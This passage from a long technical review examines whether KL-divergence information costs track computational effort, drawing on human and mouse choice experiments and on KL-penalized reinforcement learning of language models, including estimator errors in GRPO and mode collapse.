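*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves the general result for independent items whose rewards add up. Tilting each item gives the same policy as tilting the whole sequence, with the same reward and KL divergence. But sampling whole sequences takes exponentially more draws as they get longer, because the draws needed for each item multiply instead of adding up as they do when the agent works item by item. The KL divergence adds up in both cases, so it can't be used to tell an easy search from an infeasible one.

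To work item by item, the agent has to calculate a reward at every step, which may take a lot of computation, and the reward has to split into parts. The value of a mathematical proof, for example, may not split this way because it may depend on the last line. According to the paper, language-model text almost certainly satisfies neither of its assumptions.

### Stopping a Markov chain early

*Non-Equilibrium Relations for Bounded Rational Decision-Making in Changing Environments* (Grau-Moya, Krüger and Braun, 2017) describes an agent that can act at any moment. The agent starts with a draw from its default policy. At each step it draws another candidate and switches if the new one is at least as good. If the new one is worse, it switches with probability exp(−α × the loss in reward). This is a form of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, and with more steps the agent's choice approaches a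 draw from the tilted policy. The agent compares each candidate only with the current one, so it does not need to know the highest reward.

The customer's choices at α = 1 change as follows.

| Steps | Soup | Salad | Curry | Expected reward | KL divergence (nats) | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.57 |
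| 3 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| No limit | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

This is a concrete version of the interrupted search that Ortega and Braun use to defend the model. In this example, the intermediate policies are also close to the tilted policies for smaller values of α. After three steps, the customer has moved 0.178 nats from the default, and a tilted policy would have to move 0.175 to reach the same reward. The KL divergence rises with the number of steps at first, but it has almost stopped rising after ten, and an agent that continues for a thousand more will depart no further from its default.

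In interrupted rejection sampling, the agent falls back on its default if it has accepted nothing after k tries, so its policy is a linear mixture of the default and the tilted policy. With α = 1 and four tries, the customer falls back on her default 29% of the time, and her expected reward is 0.84. The Markov chain with four draws gives the same expected reward, while best-of-4 gives 1.10. Raising α improves the chain, and in the limit it always keeps the better candidate and becomes best-of-n.

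### When rewards change during deliberation

Grau-Moya and colleagues use these processes to study an agent whose environment changes before it has finished adapting. Suppose the customer's three dishes were equally good until new recipes made them worth 0, 1 and 2. If she orders before she has adapted, her expected reward is 0.40. With time to adapt at α = 1, her free energy would be 0.68, so she loses 0.28 by ordering before she adapts.

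Suppose the recipes improve in ten equal steps, and she adapts fully, but only after each step. Grau-Moya and colleagues count what each change adds to the value of the dishes she is currently ordering. By this measure, her total loss is 0.03, compared with 0.15 if there were two steps. The loss approaches zero as the number of steps grows, just as compressing a gas more slowly wastes less energy.

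An agent that deliberates too briefly before acting also fails to reach the maximum free energy. After one step of the Markov chain, for example, the customer's free energy is 0.11 below it.

The starting and final policies are the same whether the recipes change suddenly or gradually, so the KL divergence between them is also the same. The loss still differs by a factor of nine, because it depends on how fast the recipes change relative to how fast the agent adapts. A theory of deliberation therefore needs to describe how fast the agent adapts, which the KL divergence does not. Grau-Moya and colleagues explicitly assume that the KL divergence measures effort, so these results do not show that it does. They also assume that the agent's actions do not affect how the rewards change.

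### Large departures that are easy, small ones that are hard

A person who has to dial an unknown seven-digit number might start from a default policy that gives all ten million numbers equal probability. A policy that always dials the right number has a KL divergence of ln 10⁷, or 16.1 nats, from that default. Finding the number by random search would take ten million attempts on average, while someone who has memorised it can dial it in a few seconds. The final policy and its KL divergence are the same in both cases.

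A defender of the model could reply that the memorised number is now part of the person's default, so there is no departure. That may reasonably describe a habit, but if the default includes everything an agent can do with little effort, the claim that departures take effort becomes true by definition. To test the model, a researcher has to fix the default without first looking at which actions take the most effort.

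In other problems, a small departure takes a huge amount of computation. Suppose a 600-digit number is the product of two primes of similar size, and someone offers a prize for the last digit of the smaller prime. That digit must be 1, 3, 7 or 9, and a reasonable default gives each a probability of about 1/4. Always answering correctly is a departure of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which is less than the customer needs to order curry every day. But the known way to find the digit is to factor the number, which no published method makes practical on ordinary computers.

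The problem is hard because the agent can't easily check a guess. If the default gave the prime itself a probability of one quarter, the agent could sample a few candidates and test each by division, but it has no comparable test for the last digit. Ortega and colleagues assume that an agent can evaluate any option in a fixed number of steps. This assumption fails here and in the decision problems of Liu's theorem. Those problems have only a handful of actions, so any departure from an even default is small, but no fast algorithm can always find the best action.

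### A minimum that no strategy removes

Gottwald and Braun take a more general view, in which the KL divergence may be a minimum cost rather than a measure of actual effort. They call their basic step of deliberation an "elementary computation". This step moves probability towards an option the agent already favours, which is the reverse of a transfer that economists use to study inequality, where money moves from a richer person to a poorer one.

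Every such step must raise the cost, but many pairs of policies are not connected by such steps. With three equally likely options, neither (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) nor (2/5, 2/5, 1/5) leads to the other. The KL divergence is higher for the first, at 0.059 nats against 0.044. Another permissible measure, based on the sum of 1/p² over the three probabilities p, is higher for the second. Elementary computations alone therefore do not determine which of the two takes more effort.

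The argument for a minimum rests on their result that splitting a decision into stages can lower its cost under other f-divergences, but not under the KL divergence. If choosing between two equally likely options costs one unit, choosing one of 1,024 in a single step costs 1,023 units under the chi-squared divergence, but only 10 if the agent repeatedly halves the set. Under the KL divergence, the choice costs 10 units either way.

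Both kinds of counterexample are compatible with treating the KL divergence as a minimum. Singling out a seven-digit number takes at least 23 yes-or-no distinctions, even for someone who remembers it, and the prize for the last digit of a prime shows that the actual effort can be far above the minimum. However, knowing only a minimum gives little indication of how hard a given problem is. Gottwald and Braun also leave open the stronger claim that every reasonable cost is a multiple of the KL divergence plus a nonnegative term, and they do not know what conditions would make it true.

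### Where nats track effort

Information cost tracks computation most closely when an agent searches by drawing independent candidates from its default policy, can check each one quickly, and cannot build a good candidate from parts. The KL divergence then equals the logarithm of the number of draws for a quantilizer, and nearly equals it for best-of-n when repeats are rare. For the tilted policy, the logarithm of the number of draws also includes the shortfall term, which can be much larger than the KL divergence.

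Even in these cases, effort grows exponentially with the number of nats. Doubling the number of draws adds ln 2 nats, whether the increase is from one to two or from 1,000 to 2,000. If each draw takes the same time, a constant penalty per nat greatly understates the effort of a long search, and a person searching one candidate at a time should take exponentially longer to respond as the nats increase. A fixed budget avoids this problem because a limit on the number of draws is also a limit on its logarithm. The budget version is therefore easier to defend as a description of limited computation than the version with a constant penalty.

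Most practical problems have structure that a good algorithm can use, or options that take a lot of computation to evaluate. For these, the analyst has to specify which procedure the agent follows and how much computation each step takes. Russell and Subramanian's approach also requires this information, which the free-energy model had seemed to make unnecessary.

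## Experiments with people and animals

Psychologists and economists have tested the trade-off by giving people choices with known rewards and studying their mistakes. Most of these tests concern the version in which an agent needs information about its situation to choose well and its default policy is how often it takes each action across all situations.

### Mistakes that lean towards frequent actions

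Lai and Gershman showed 200 online participants one of three pictures at a time. Participants had two seconds to press one of three keys, then saw whether they were right, and earned a bonus for right answers. They had to learn the right keys by trial and error, and usually saw each picture 30 times.

Suppose key A is correct for the first two pictures, key B is correct for the third, and key C is never correct. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, and α is ln 9. In the policy compression model, the best default policy presses A 71% of the time and B 29%. On the third picture, the agent presses A 21% of the time and never presses C. An agent that follows the ordinary logit rule at the same α presses A and C 9% of the time each on that picture.

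In the first task, one picture appeared three times as often as each of the others, so its key was correct more often. When shown either of the rarer pictures, people pressed the frequent picture's key more than the other wrong key, although both gave the same reward. The effect sizes (Cohen's d, the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people) were 0.25 and 0.15. If the differences are normally distributed, about 60% and 56% of people showed this predicted bias, compared with 50% by chance. The bias was absent in a control block that showed all three pictures equally often.

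In the second task, the same key was right for every picture, and two of the pictures also had a second right key that earned the same reward. People preferred the shared key on both, with effect sizes of 0.31 and 0.34. This is the clearest evidence of the bias, because a person who cared only about reward would have no reason to prefer either key.

The preference was still much weaker than under the best policy, which is to press the shared key every time. This policy gives a right answer on every trial with zero policy complexity, so an agent that knew the rewards would follow it however low its capacity. People's policy complexity was only slightly lower than in the control block (d = 0.20). One likely reason is that they had to discover the rewards, and someone who has found a key that works for a picture has little reason to try another.

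The third task cut the time limit from two seconds to one. Two of the pictures shared a best key, and people under time pressure pressed it more often on the third picture, where it was not the best choice.

| Change in the task | Result | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| One picture three times as frequent | Wrong presses lean towards its key | 0.15 to 0.25 |
| One key right for every picture | People prefer it to another right key | 0.31 to 0.34 |
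| Time limit cut from 2 seconds to 1 | Policy complexity falls | 0.50 |
| Time limit cut from 2 seconds to 1 | More presses of the shared key on the third picture | 0.32 |

Leaning towards the shared key also seems to help people who use little information. In the second task, among participants with low policy complexity, those who leaned more towards that key gained more reward relative to the control block (a correlation of 0.79). There was no clear relationship among those with high complexity.

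Lai and Gershman compared their model with two kinds of alternative model. The first is standard reinforcement learning, which learns a value for each key on each picture and then applies the logit rule. The second adds a working memory that learns a picture's key immediately but soon forgets it. Both treat each picture separately, so they predict no preference between keys that earn equal reward on a picture.

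The comparison was much less informative about how people set α. The five versions of policy compression included one with a fixed α, one whose α adjusts to a limit on information and one whose α adjusts to a target reward. Their fit scores were very close. When Lai and Gershman simulated data from their preferred version, which uses both the limit and the target, they could not reliably identify it from the scores. They preferred that version because it came closest to reproducing how people's reward, complexity and response times changed during learning.

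The simulated data separated the policy compression models from the rival models by a wide margin. However, all the models were fit to response times as well as choices, and the rivals used a different model of response time, so the margin can't be credited entirely to the bias in people's choices.

### Less time to decide

If using information takes time, people with more complex policies should respond more slowly. They did in all three of Lai and Gershman's tasks, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.67, whereas the rival models predicted that they would respond faster. The fall in complexity under time pressure is weaker evidence for this particular model. Lai and Gershman modeled the shorter time limit with a separate, lower capacity fitted to the data, so the theory predicted the direction of the change but not its size.

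Their participants knew the time limit and could plan for it. In *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*, Ortega and Stocker (2016) came closer to the interrupted search that Ortega and Braun use to justify the free energy. They gave 30 people puzzles that lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds and did not tell them which limit applied. Each puzzle had six patches of black and white circles. The participant chose black or white for each of three central circles, aiming to match every patch in at least one place. Only one of the eight possible combinations solved each puzzle.

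Ortega and Stocker took each person's overall frequency of the eight choices as the default. They inferred a utility for every choice in every puzzle and an α for each time limit. With less time, people's choices moved towards the default. The average error of the fit was 0.035 bits, compared with 0.050 bits for a logit rule with no default. The inferred α rose by a roughly constant amount with each doubling of the time limit.

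The small error is limited evidence for the model, because the model has many parameters relative to the data. For five puzzles and three time limits, each person's data consist of 105 independent choice probabilities. The model describes them with 37 fitted numbers and seven more for the default, which also comes from the test choices. The logit rule does not use those seven, so it should fit somewhat worse even if people have no default. The good fit does suggest that one set of utilities works at all three time limits, which is the more important test of the model. But three time limits are too few to establish how α depends on time.

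It is also unclear how much people reasoned to solve the puzzles. They had practised four of the five puzzles for ten seconds at a time. The fifth was the most common puzzle with its colours reversed, so people could have solved it by reversing the familiar answer, but they did not learn to do this. Ortega and Stocker think practice probably taught people to recognise visual features of the familiar puzzles. The time limits may therefore have restricted recognition more than reasoning.

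### Ignoring some of the actions

A person can easily consider all the options when there are only three keys. Liu and Gershman used six pictures and seven keys to study what happens when there are more. Each of six number keys paid 1 for one picture and lost 0.18 for the other five. The seventh key, a safe choice, always paid 0.2. The time limits were 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds, and participants lost 1 if they missed one. They had seen the correct key for every picture before the test.

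With more time, people used more of the keys, chose the safe one less often and earned more. People who used more keys also had more complex policies (a correlation of 0.67), partly because the number of keys a person uses puts an upper limit on policy complexity.

Many people never pressed some of the number keys. Someone who answers three pictures perfectly and presses the safe key for the rest earns an average reward of 0.60, with a policy complexity of 1.24 nats. With the same complexity, they could use all six number keys, be right 88% of the time and average 0.86. The six number keys are interchangeable apart from the pictures they match, so a limit on information is no reason to use only three of them.

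Liu and Gershman explain this with a second limit. On their account, people first reduce the problem to a few actions and then find a good compressed policy for those. But the experiment recorded only which keys people pressed, not which ones they considered. A person who considered all seven keys each time but could remember only three of the picture-key pairs would behave the same way.

Neither limit explains everyone's behaviour. A group of 13 participants used six or seven keys but earned an average reward below 0.15, so they would have done better by always pressing the safe key. Liu and Gershman suggest that these participants misjudged how much reward each key gave. The main results held without them. Liu and Gershman had already excluded 26 of the 101 people recruited for missing at least 20 deadlines, so the analysis provides little evidence about those who struggled most with time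 pressure.

### Raising the stakes

None of these experiments varied the size of the rewards to test whether people face a penalty per nat or a fixed budget, though economists have run this test. Higher stakes should make people more accurate only if they face a penalty.

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, showed people a screen of 100 red and blue balls. The best choice depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone could get the answer right by counting. People therefore made mistakes because they were unwilling to make the effort.

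In the experiment on stakes, 52 people decided whether 49 or 51 balls were red. Both numbers were equally likely, and a right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards the chance of winning $40. Average accuracy rose from 67% at 5 points to 75% at 95 points. This rules out a fixed budget, at least for the group as a whole, but the rise is far too small for a constant penalty per nat. If α stayed the same, someone who is right 67% of the time for 5 points would make about one mistake in 700,000 decisions for 95 points.

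Averages can mislead because a group of people with different penalties responds to the stakes more slowly than any one penalty would imply. But Dean and Neligh found the same pattern within individuals when they compared each person's accuracy at pairs of reward levels. In 66 of 221 comparisons, accuracy rose significantly less than the constant penalty predicts, and in 8 it rose significantly more. Caplin and Dean, in *Behavioral Implications of Rational Inattention with Shannon Entropy*, had also found people less responsive to incentives than the model implies.

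One fix is to raise the mutual information to a power, so that each further nat is penalized more than the last. The best-fitting power was about 4.2, so acquiring twice as much information carries about 19 times the penalty. This penalty lies between the two simple versions, since it approaches a fixed budget as the power increases. It also agrees qualitatively with random search, where effort grows much faster than the number of nats.

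A second fix keeps the penalty constant but replaces Shannon entropy with a more flexible family of uncertainty measures called generalised entropy. It fits the data from this experiment as well as the first. The data therefore show that the standard penalty is wrong, but not whether the penalty per nat rises or Shannon entropy is the wrong measure.

A more general model of rational inattention did better. It assumes that people choose what to find out by weighing the benefit against some cost, which need not involve mutual information. In the experiment on stakes, 81% of people showed no significant violation of this model. The test is easy to pass, since it mainly requires that accuracy not fall as rewards rise and that people use what they learn.

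Dean and Neligh ran a harder test, based on the prediction that adding an option can make people choose an existing one more often. They offered 28 people a choice between a sure 50 points and an option that paid slightly more than 50 if 51 balls were red and less if 49 were. When 51 were red, people took the second option 28% of the time. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which paid 100 points if 49 balls were red and nothing otherwise. This made it worthwhile to find out how many balls were red, and people took the second option 56% of the time when 51 were. A model that adds random noise to fixed values can't produce this increase, and neither can a model in which people always receive the same information.

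### When one answer becomes more likely

In another experiment, researchers told 54 people how likely each of two states was and varied those odds. With a mutual-information penalty, a person's confidence after making a choice should stay the same as the odds change. For example, the restaurant customer at α = ln 9 was right 90% of the time whichever dish she ordered, until one cook worked so often that she stopped finding out who was there and always ordered the same dish.

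Dean and Neligh measured each person's confidence level with even odds and used it to predict when that person would stop looking. Between 27% and 35% of those predicted to stop always chose the likelier answer, depending on the odds, compared with 0% to 13% of those predicted to keep looking. People predicted to stop were therefore more likely to do so, but most of them kept looking. Small variations in how hard each screen was could explain part of this, because a person might notice the answer on an unusually easy screen.

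The confidence prediction held up better for people who should have kept looking. One of six comparisons with the even-odds condition showed a difference, significant only at the weak 10% level.

### Telling similar situations apart

Mutual information does not depend on how similar two situations are. Distinguishing 50 red balls from 51 requires as much information as distinguishing 50 from 60, provided the probabilities and rewards are the same. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2019), in *Rationally Inattentive Behavior*, identify this as the defining property of the mutual-information cost and call it invariance under compression. An agent with this cost behaves identically in all situations with the same rewards.

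Dean and Neligh tested the property with 23 people, who had to give one answer if fewer than half the balls were red and another if more than half were. All the numbers on one side of an even split had the same rewards, so the property implies equal accuracy for all of them. Instead, accuracy rose by about three percentage points with each extra ball of distance from an even split.

The replacement that worked best here adds a separate cost for telling neighbouring numbers apart, a "neighbourhood" cost that Benjamin Hébert and Michael Woodford had proposed. The table compares the replacements using the Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models.

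| Cost of information | Stakes experiment | Similar-numbers experiment | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 372 | 479 | 1,681 |
| With neighbourhoods | 372 | 313 | 1,675 |
| With neighbourhoods, raised to a power | 41 | 315 | 647 |
| Generalised entropy with neighbourhoods | 42 | 315 | 624 |

Neighbourhoods make no difference to the stakes experiment because it had only two states. Fitting both experiments well requires both changes. The published version of the study, Dean and Neligh (2023), likewise favours a cost that allows a more flexible response to incentives and makes some states harder to distinguish than others.

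Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2022) define wider families of replacement costs that analysts can handle with the original theory's Lagrangian methods. In one important family, the cost is the expected reduction in a measure of uncertainty that need not be Shannon's entropy. But a person with one of these other costs would not generally follow the tilted policy, because its exponential formula depends on which measure is used.

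### Mice and dopamine

In *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, Gershman and Lak (2024) looked for the trade-off in existing recordings from five mice. In each trial, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to report the side. Correct answers earned water, and in each block of trials one side earned twice as much as the other. The contrast of the stripes varied, which gave nine different situations.

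Across 55 sessions, the mice's rewards were typically within about 3% of the most they could have earned at the same policy complexity. Their choices were also biased towards the side they chose more often in that session, as the model predicts. Removing this bias from the model made the fit clearly worse.

As with the balls, though, the standard cost can't explain why mice make more mistakes when the pattern is faint. The reward for a correct answer did not depend on contrast, so the compressed policy should be equally accurate for faint and bold patterns on the same side. To allow for some uncertainty about what the mouse saw, Gershman and Lak blurred the rewards of neighbouring contrasts together. Performance in this task is therefore limited at least partly by vision.

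The recordings also show how a brain might learn compressed policies. Dopamine neurons respond strongly when a reward is larger than expected, and many neuroscientists think this signal drives learning. Lai and Gershman's learning model predicts a weaker signal when an action departs from the animal's usual behaviour. Using the model's measure of departure, Gershman and Lak found that larger departures went with smaller dopamine responses, after controlling for the water received and the average reward for that choice.

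The departure and the amount of water were correlated at 0.53, which makes their effects difficult to separate. Adding the departure did improve the statistical model enough to justify the extra parameter. The mouse may instead have expected more water when it could see the pattern clearly, an expectation that the average reward did not fully capture. Mice choose more consistently on clear patterns, which raises the measured departure, and an expected reward produces a smaller dopamine response. To show that the penalty shapes behaviour, an experimenter would have to change the dopamine signal and see whether the animal's policy became simpler or more complex.

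### Limited information, repetition or motor habit

People may also favour a key simply because they have pressed it often. More than a century ago, the psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that people tend to repeat an action whether or not it brings a reward. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* (2025) reports such a bias. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* (2026), computational modelling suggests that people form habits through repetition alone, and that a habit's strength depends on how often they have repeated the action.

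This explanation is hard to separate from policy compression, because a habit can enter the equations in the same way as Lai and Gershman's default, even if there is no limit on information. A habit model would also make the same prediction about time pressure, because if hurrying weakens the influence of the picture, the habit has more influence on the choice.

Lai and Gershman's rival models had no general tendency to repeat a key across pictures, so the models' failure to predict the bias does not rule out repetition as an explanation. Lai and Gershman acknowledge that motor habits and effects of the previous trial may also contribute. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven data sets from 594 people in similar learning tasks. The best explanation combined fast working memory with a slower, habit-like process. If that process links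 each picture to its own key, it does not explain why people carry a key over from one picture to another. A more general habit of pressing the same key would explain this.

Different experiments could distinguish between these explanations. Moving the answers between keys from trial to trial would show whether people repeat a choice or a finger movement. An experimenter could also instruct people to press one key many times without reward. Those presses would affect a habit based on repetition but not a default calculated from the rewards.

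Even if a limit on information causes the bias, we don't know whether it is a limit on ability. People's policy complexity was moderately consistent across Lai and Gershman's three tasks, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.57. This could reflect a stable capacity or how much effort each person was willing to make for a small bonus. People responded to the stakes in Dean and Neligh's experiment, which suggests that willingness matters, at least when people have unlimited time.

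### From a few keys to open-ended choice

These tasks are small by design. With three equally frequent pictures, policy complexity can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Calculating the best compressed policy requires knowing every action, its reward in each situation and how often each situation occurs. The experimenter knows all of this, but Liu and Gershman point out that researchers can't easily establish any of it for open-ended choices. For example, someone deciding what to do on a free afternoon has no list of options, and nobody else knows how much they value each one.

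There are some signs that the results also apply to open-ended questions. Liu and Gershman cite studies in which people answering such questions think of only a few options, mostly ones that are good in many situations. With less time, people's answers to different questions become more alike. A compressed policy also makes actions more alike across situations, since at low complexity an agent should take whichever action is best on average. In simulations with 32 actions, Liu and Gershman found that sampling actions by their average value helped most when the agent could consider few actions and use little information. The advantage disappeared when the agent corrected for having sampled good actions more often, so it depends on how the agent uses the options it has thought of.

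People may not always prefer simpler policies. Lai and Gershman mention evidence that in games with no explicit reward, people sometimes seek more control over what happens, which requires a more complex policy. Their own tasks could not reveal such a preference because people earned money for pressing the right key.

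## Training neural networks with an explicit penalty for leaving the default

Psychologists have to work out a person's default and reward from behaviour, but the developers of a neural network choose both. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and so to every complete response to a prompt. Developers usually take a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, as the default π₀. They then adjust the network to maximise the free energy, which in this field's notation is

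J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

where x is a response drawn from the network's policy π, r is its reward, and β is the penalty per nat, which is 1/α.

In each round of training, the network writes several responses to a prompt. A program or a second network scores them, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. The penalty works like subtracting β ln[π(x)/π₀(x)] from each score. A response that is ten times as likely as under the default loses 2.3β, and one that is less likely than under the default gets a higher score.

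In deep reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn to play games or control robots, researchers have used the penalty to carry behaviour from one task to another. In 2019 Alexandre Galashov and colleagues trained a default policy alongside the agent but withheld some information from the default policy so that it would learn behaviour useful in many situations. A default policy that cannot tell tasks apart does best by matching the agent's average behaviour across them, as in rational inattention.

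Natasha Jaques and colleagues applied the penalty to networks that generate sequences in 2017 and to dialogue in 2019. Also in 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues combined it with a reward model, a network that predicts which of two texts a person would prefer, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. More recent training for mathematics and coding often replaces the reward model with an automatic check of the answer.

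In all this work, developers use the penalty to keep the text fluent, preserve earlier skills and limit the damage from a faulty reward. β therefore reflects how much they trust the default relative to the reward. The penalty does not represent any resource the machine is short of. A trained network does the same arithmetic per token whatever value of β was used in training, and the penalty adds computation to training because developers must also run the default model on every response.

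### The base model as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the tilted policy π* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior by the strength of the evidence and then rescales. On this reading, the base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence that a response is good, and π* is the posterior. Training brings the network as close as possible to that posterior, an approach known as variational inference.

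The Bayesian reading explains why the penalty is needed. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures exactly what people want and the algorithm explores perfectly. Researchers had already seen networks trained for reward lose fluency and variety in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. With the penalty, the best policy is the posterior, which takes its spread from the base model. Designers can also ban content this way, by setting the evidence to 0 for any text with a curse word and 1 for everything else. The posterior then excludes cursing and leaves the relative probabilities of all other texts unchanged.

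Korbak and colleagues also distinguish two ways to fail. Designers may define the wrong posterior, or training may not reach the right one. But the "evidence" in this Bayesian reading is not an observation, and the reading gives little guidance on how large β should be. They also did not explain why, in one set of experiments with human feedback, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. A tilted policy would show this pattern if the rewards of the default's responses were normally distributed. The gain in reward would then be the standard deviation of those rewards times √(2 KL).

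### Faulty gradients

To reach the tilted policy, the algorithm needs the gradient of the penalty, which gives the direction and size of each adjustment to the network. No algorithm can sum the KL divergence over every possible response, so developers estimate it from sampled ones. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compare the two most common estimators. With ρ = π₀/π for each sampled token, they are

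K1 = −ln ρ and K3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

Suppose the restaurant customer's default is 90% soup and 10% curry, and she now orders each half the time. K1 is −0.588 for soup and 1.609 for curry, while K3 is 0.212 for soup and 0.809 for curry. Both average 0.511 nats, which is the correct divergence.

An estimate of the penalty can be correct on average and still give the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the value of the estimate for each response and how often that response comes up. Adding the estimate to the reward accounts only for the change in frequency, while adding it to the loss, the function that the software differentiates, accounts only for the change in value. With K1, the change in value averages to zero, so putting K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient, but putting it in the loss adds noise and no penalty. K3 gives the wrong gradient in either place.

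The table shows how each version pushes the log-odds of curry, per unit of β, when the default is 10% curry.

| Estimator and placement | Curry now at 50% | Curry now at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward (correct) | −0.549 | +0.035 |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | 0 |
| K3 in the reward | −0.149 | −0.015 |
| K3 in the loss | −0.400 | +0.050 |

When curry is already rarer than under the default, K3 in the reward makes it rarer still. This error feeds on itself.

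Shah and colleagues trained two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every penalty strength they tried, and K1 in the loss made some runs unstable. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss were both stable. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss, with average relative improvements of 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. Some of the gap may come from penalty strength, since the same β produces a different pull toward the default in each version and weaker penalties generally scored higher.

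GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt, puts K3 in the loss. At each token, this term has the same gradient as the divergence in the other direction, KL(π₀‖π). Even perfect training with this term therefore leads to a different policy from the tilted one.

Another error arises when an older copy of the network generated the responses, as often happens in large training runs. The algorithm should weight each response by the ratio of its probability under the current network to its probability under the older one. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO omits this weight from its penalty. The paper's method, which restores the weight, scored up to 6 percentage points higher than a strong competing method on competition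 mathematics. It also changes other parts of the algorithm, so the correction may not account for the whole gain.

GRPO also changes α, the exchange rate between reward and information. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of GRPO that divides each score by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, this doubles the reward when half the answers are right and multiplies it by about ten when 1% are right. The penalty stays the same, so α differs from prompt to prompt and changes as the network improves.

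### Defaults that are too confident

Even a correctly calculated penalty can prevent learning if the default is badly calibrated. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose default policy was a neural network trained to imitate an expert. For each situation, this network gave a normal distribution over movements. The variance should have been large in situations the expert never encountered, but it shrank almost to zero.

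The penalty for moving away from the default's mean movement is proportional to the squared distance divided by twice the default's variance. With a distance of 0.5, this comes to 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The gradient grows by the same factor, so the penalty pulls the agent towards movements that are likely under the default for no good reason.

Rudner and colleagues confirmed this by changing only the default's variance and keeping its preferred movements fixed. Those movements alone achieved 60% of the best possible performance. As the variance fell, the gradients grew, training became unstable and performance suffered. They then replaced the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain further from its data. In a door-opening task with identical preferred movements, agents succeeded nearly 100% of the time with the Gaussian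 process's variances and at most 20% with variances from neural networks. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 did not solve the problem, because the default has to be less certain further from its data.

### When the correct optimum has little diversity

Suppose training does reach the tilted policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask how varied its responses would be. They use the tilted policy's log-odds, rewritten as a ratio between two responses x and y:

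π*(x)/π*(y) = [π₀(x)/π₀(y)] × exp([r(x) − r(y)]/β).

If two responses have equal rewards, the exponential is 1 and the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the default. For example, if the base model writes one correct proof a thousand times less often than another, that proof stays a thousand times rarer at every β, even when the penalty is weak.

Even a small difference in reward can largely determine the ratio of two outputs' probabilities. At β = 0.001, a value developers often use, a gap of 0.01 multiplies the ratio by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and a gap of 0.1 multiplies it by more than 10⁴³. A reward model will rarely score two equally good poems within 0.01 of each other, so the optimal policy may put almost all its probability on one of them.

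β also determines when a better but less familiar response overtakes a familiar one. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' simulations, two groups of responses had rewards of 0.75 and 1, and the default's log-probabilities for them were −4.05 and −5.95. The formula predicts that they become equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. In the simulation, the trained policy favoured the familiar group at β = 0.15 and the better one at 0.10.

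This seems to conflict with proofs that the penalty prevents collapse, such as the one in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025). The paper concludes that the tilted policy cannot collapse onto a few actions, but its proof shows only that every action the default allows keeps a probability above zero. The policy can still collapse in practice, because an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ meets that condition and the model will almost certainly never produce it.

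Reversing the KL divergence does not prevent policies from settling on one kind of answer. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes that behavior to the usual direction, KL(π‖π₀), and its relatives. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from fitting simple distributions, such as a single bell curve to data with two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks under either direction. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the reversed penalty also allows near-total concentration. If two strategies are equally likely by default, a reward gap of 50β is enough to put at least 99% of the probability on the better one, compared with a gap of only 4.6β under the usual penalty.

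### Changing the reward to keep good answers

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to raise the reward of good answers that the default makes rare. Developers set a threshold for a good answer and pick the good answer z that the default finds most likely. Every good answer y then receives the reward

r(z) + β ln[π₀(z)/π₀(y)].

In the tilted formula, the added term cancels the default's preference, so all good answers become equally likely. Suppose salad and curry are both worth 1 to the customer, soup is worth nothing, and her default is 70% soup, 20% salad and 10% curry. At α = 1, adding ln 2 to the reward for curry makes her order salad and curry each 30% of the time. Without the added term, salad would always be twice as likely as curry.

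They tested the method on Qwen3-1.7B with open-ended requests, counting the distinct kinds of answer it gave.

| Model | Distinct kinds of answer | Reward from a separate reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 4.01 | 1.17 |
| GRPO | 3.96 | 1.32 |
| Adjusted reward, usual penalty | 4.14 | 1.45 |
| Adjusted reward, reversed penalty | 4.62 | 1.60 |

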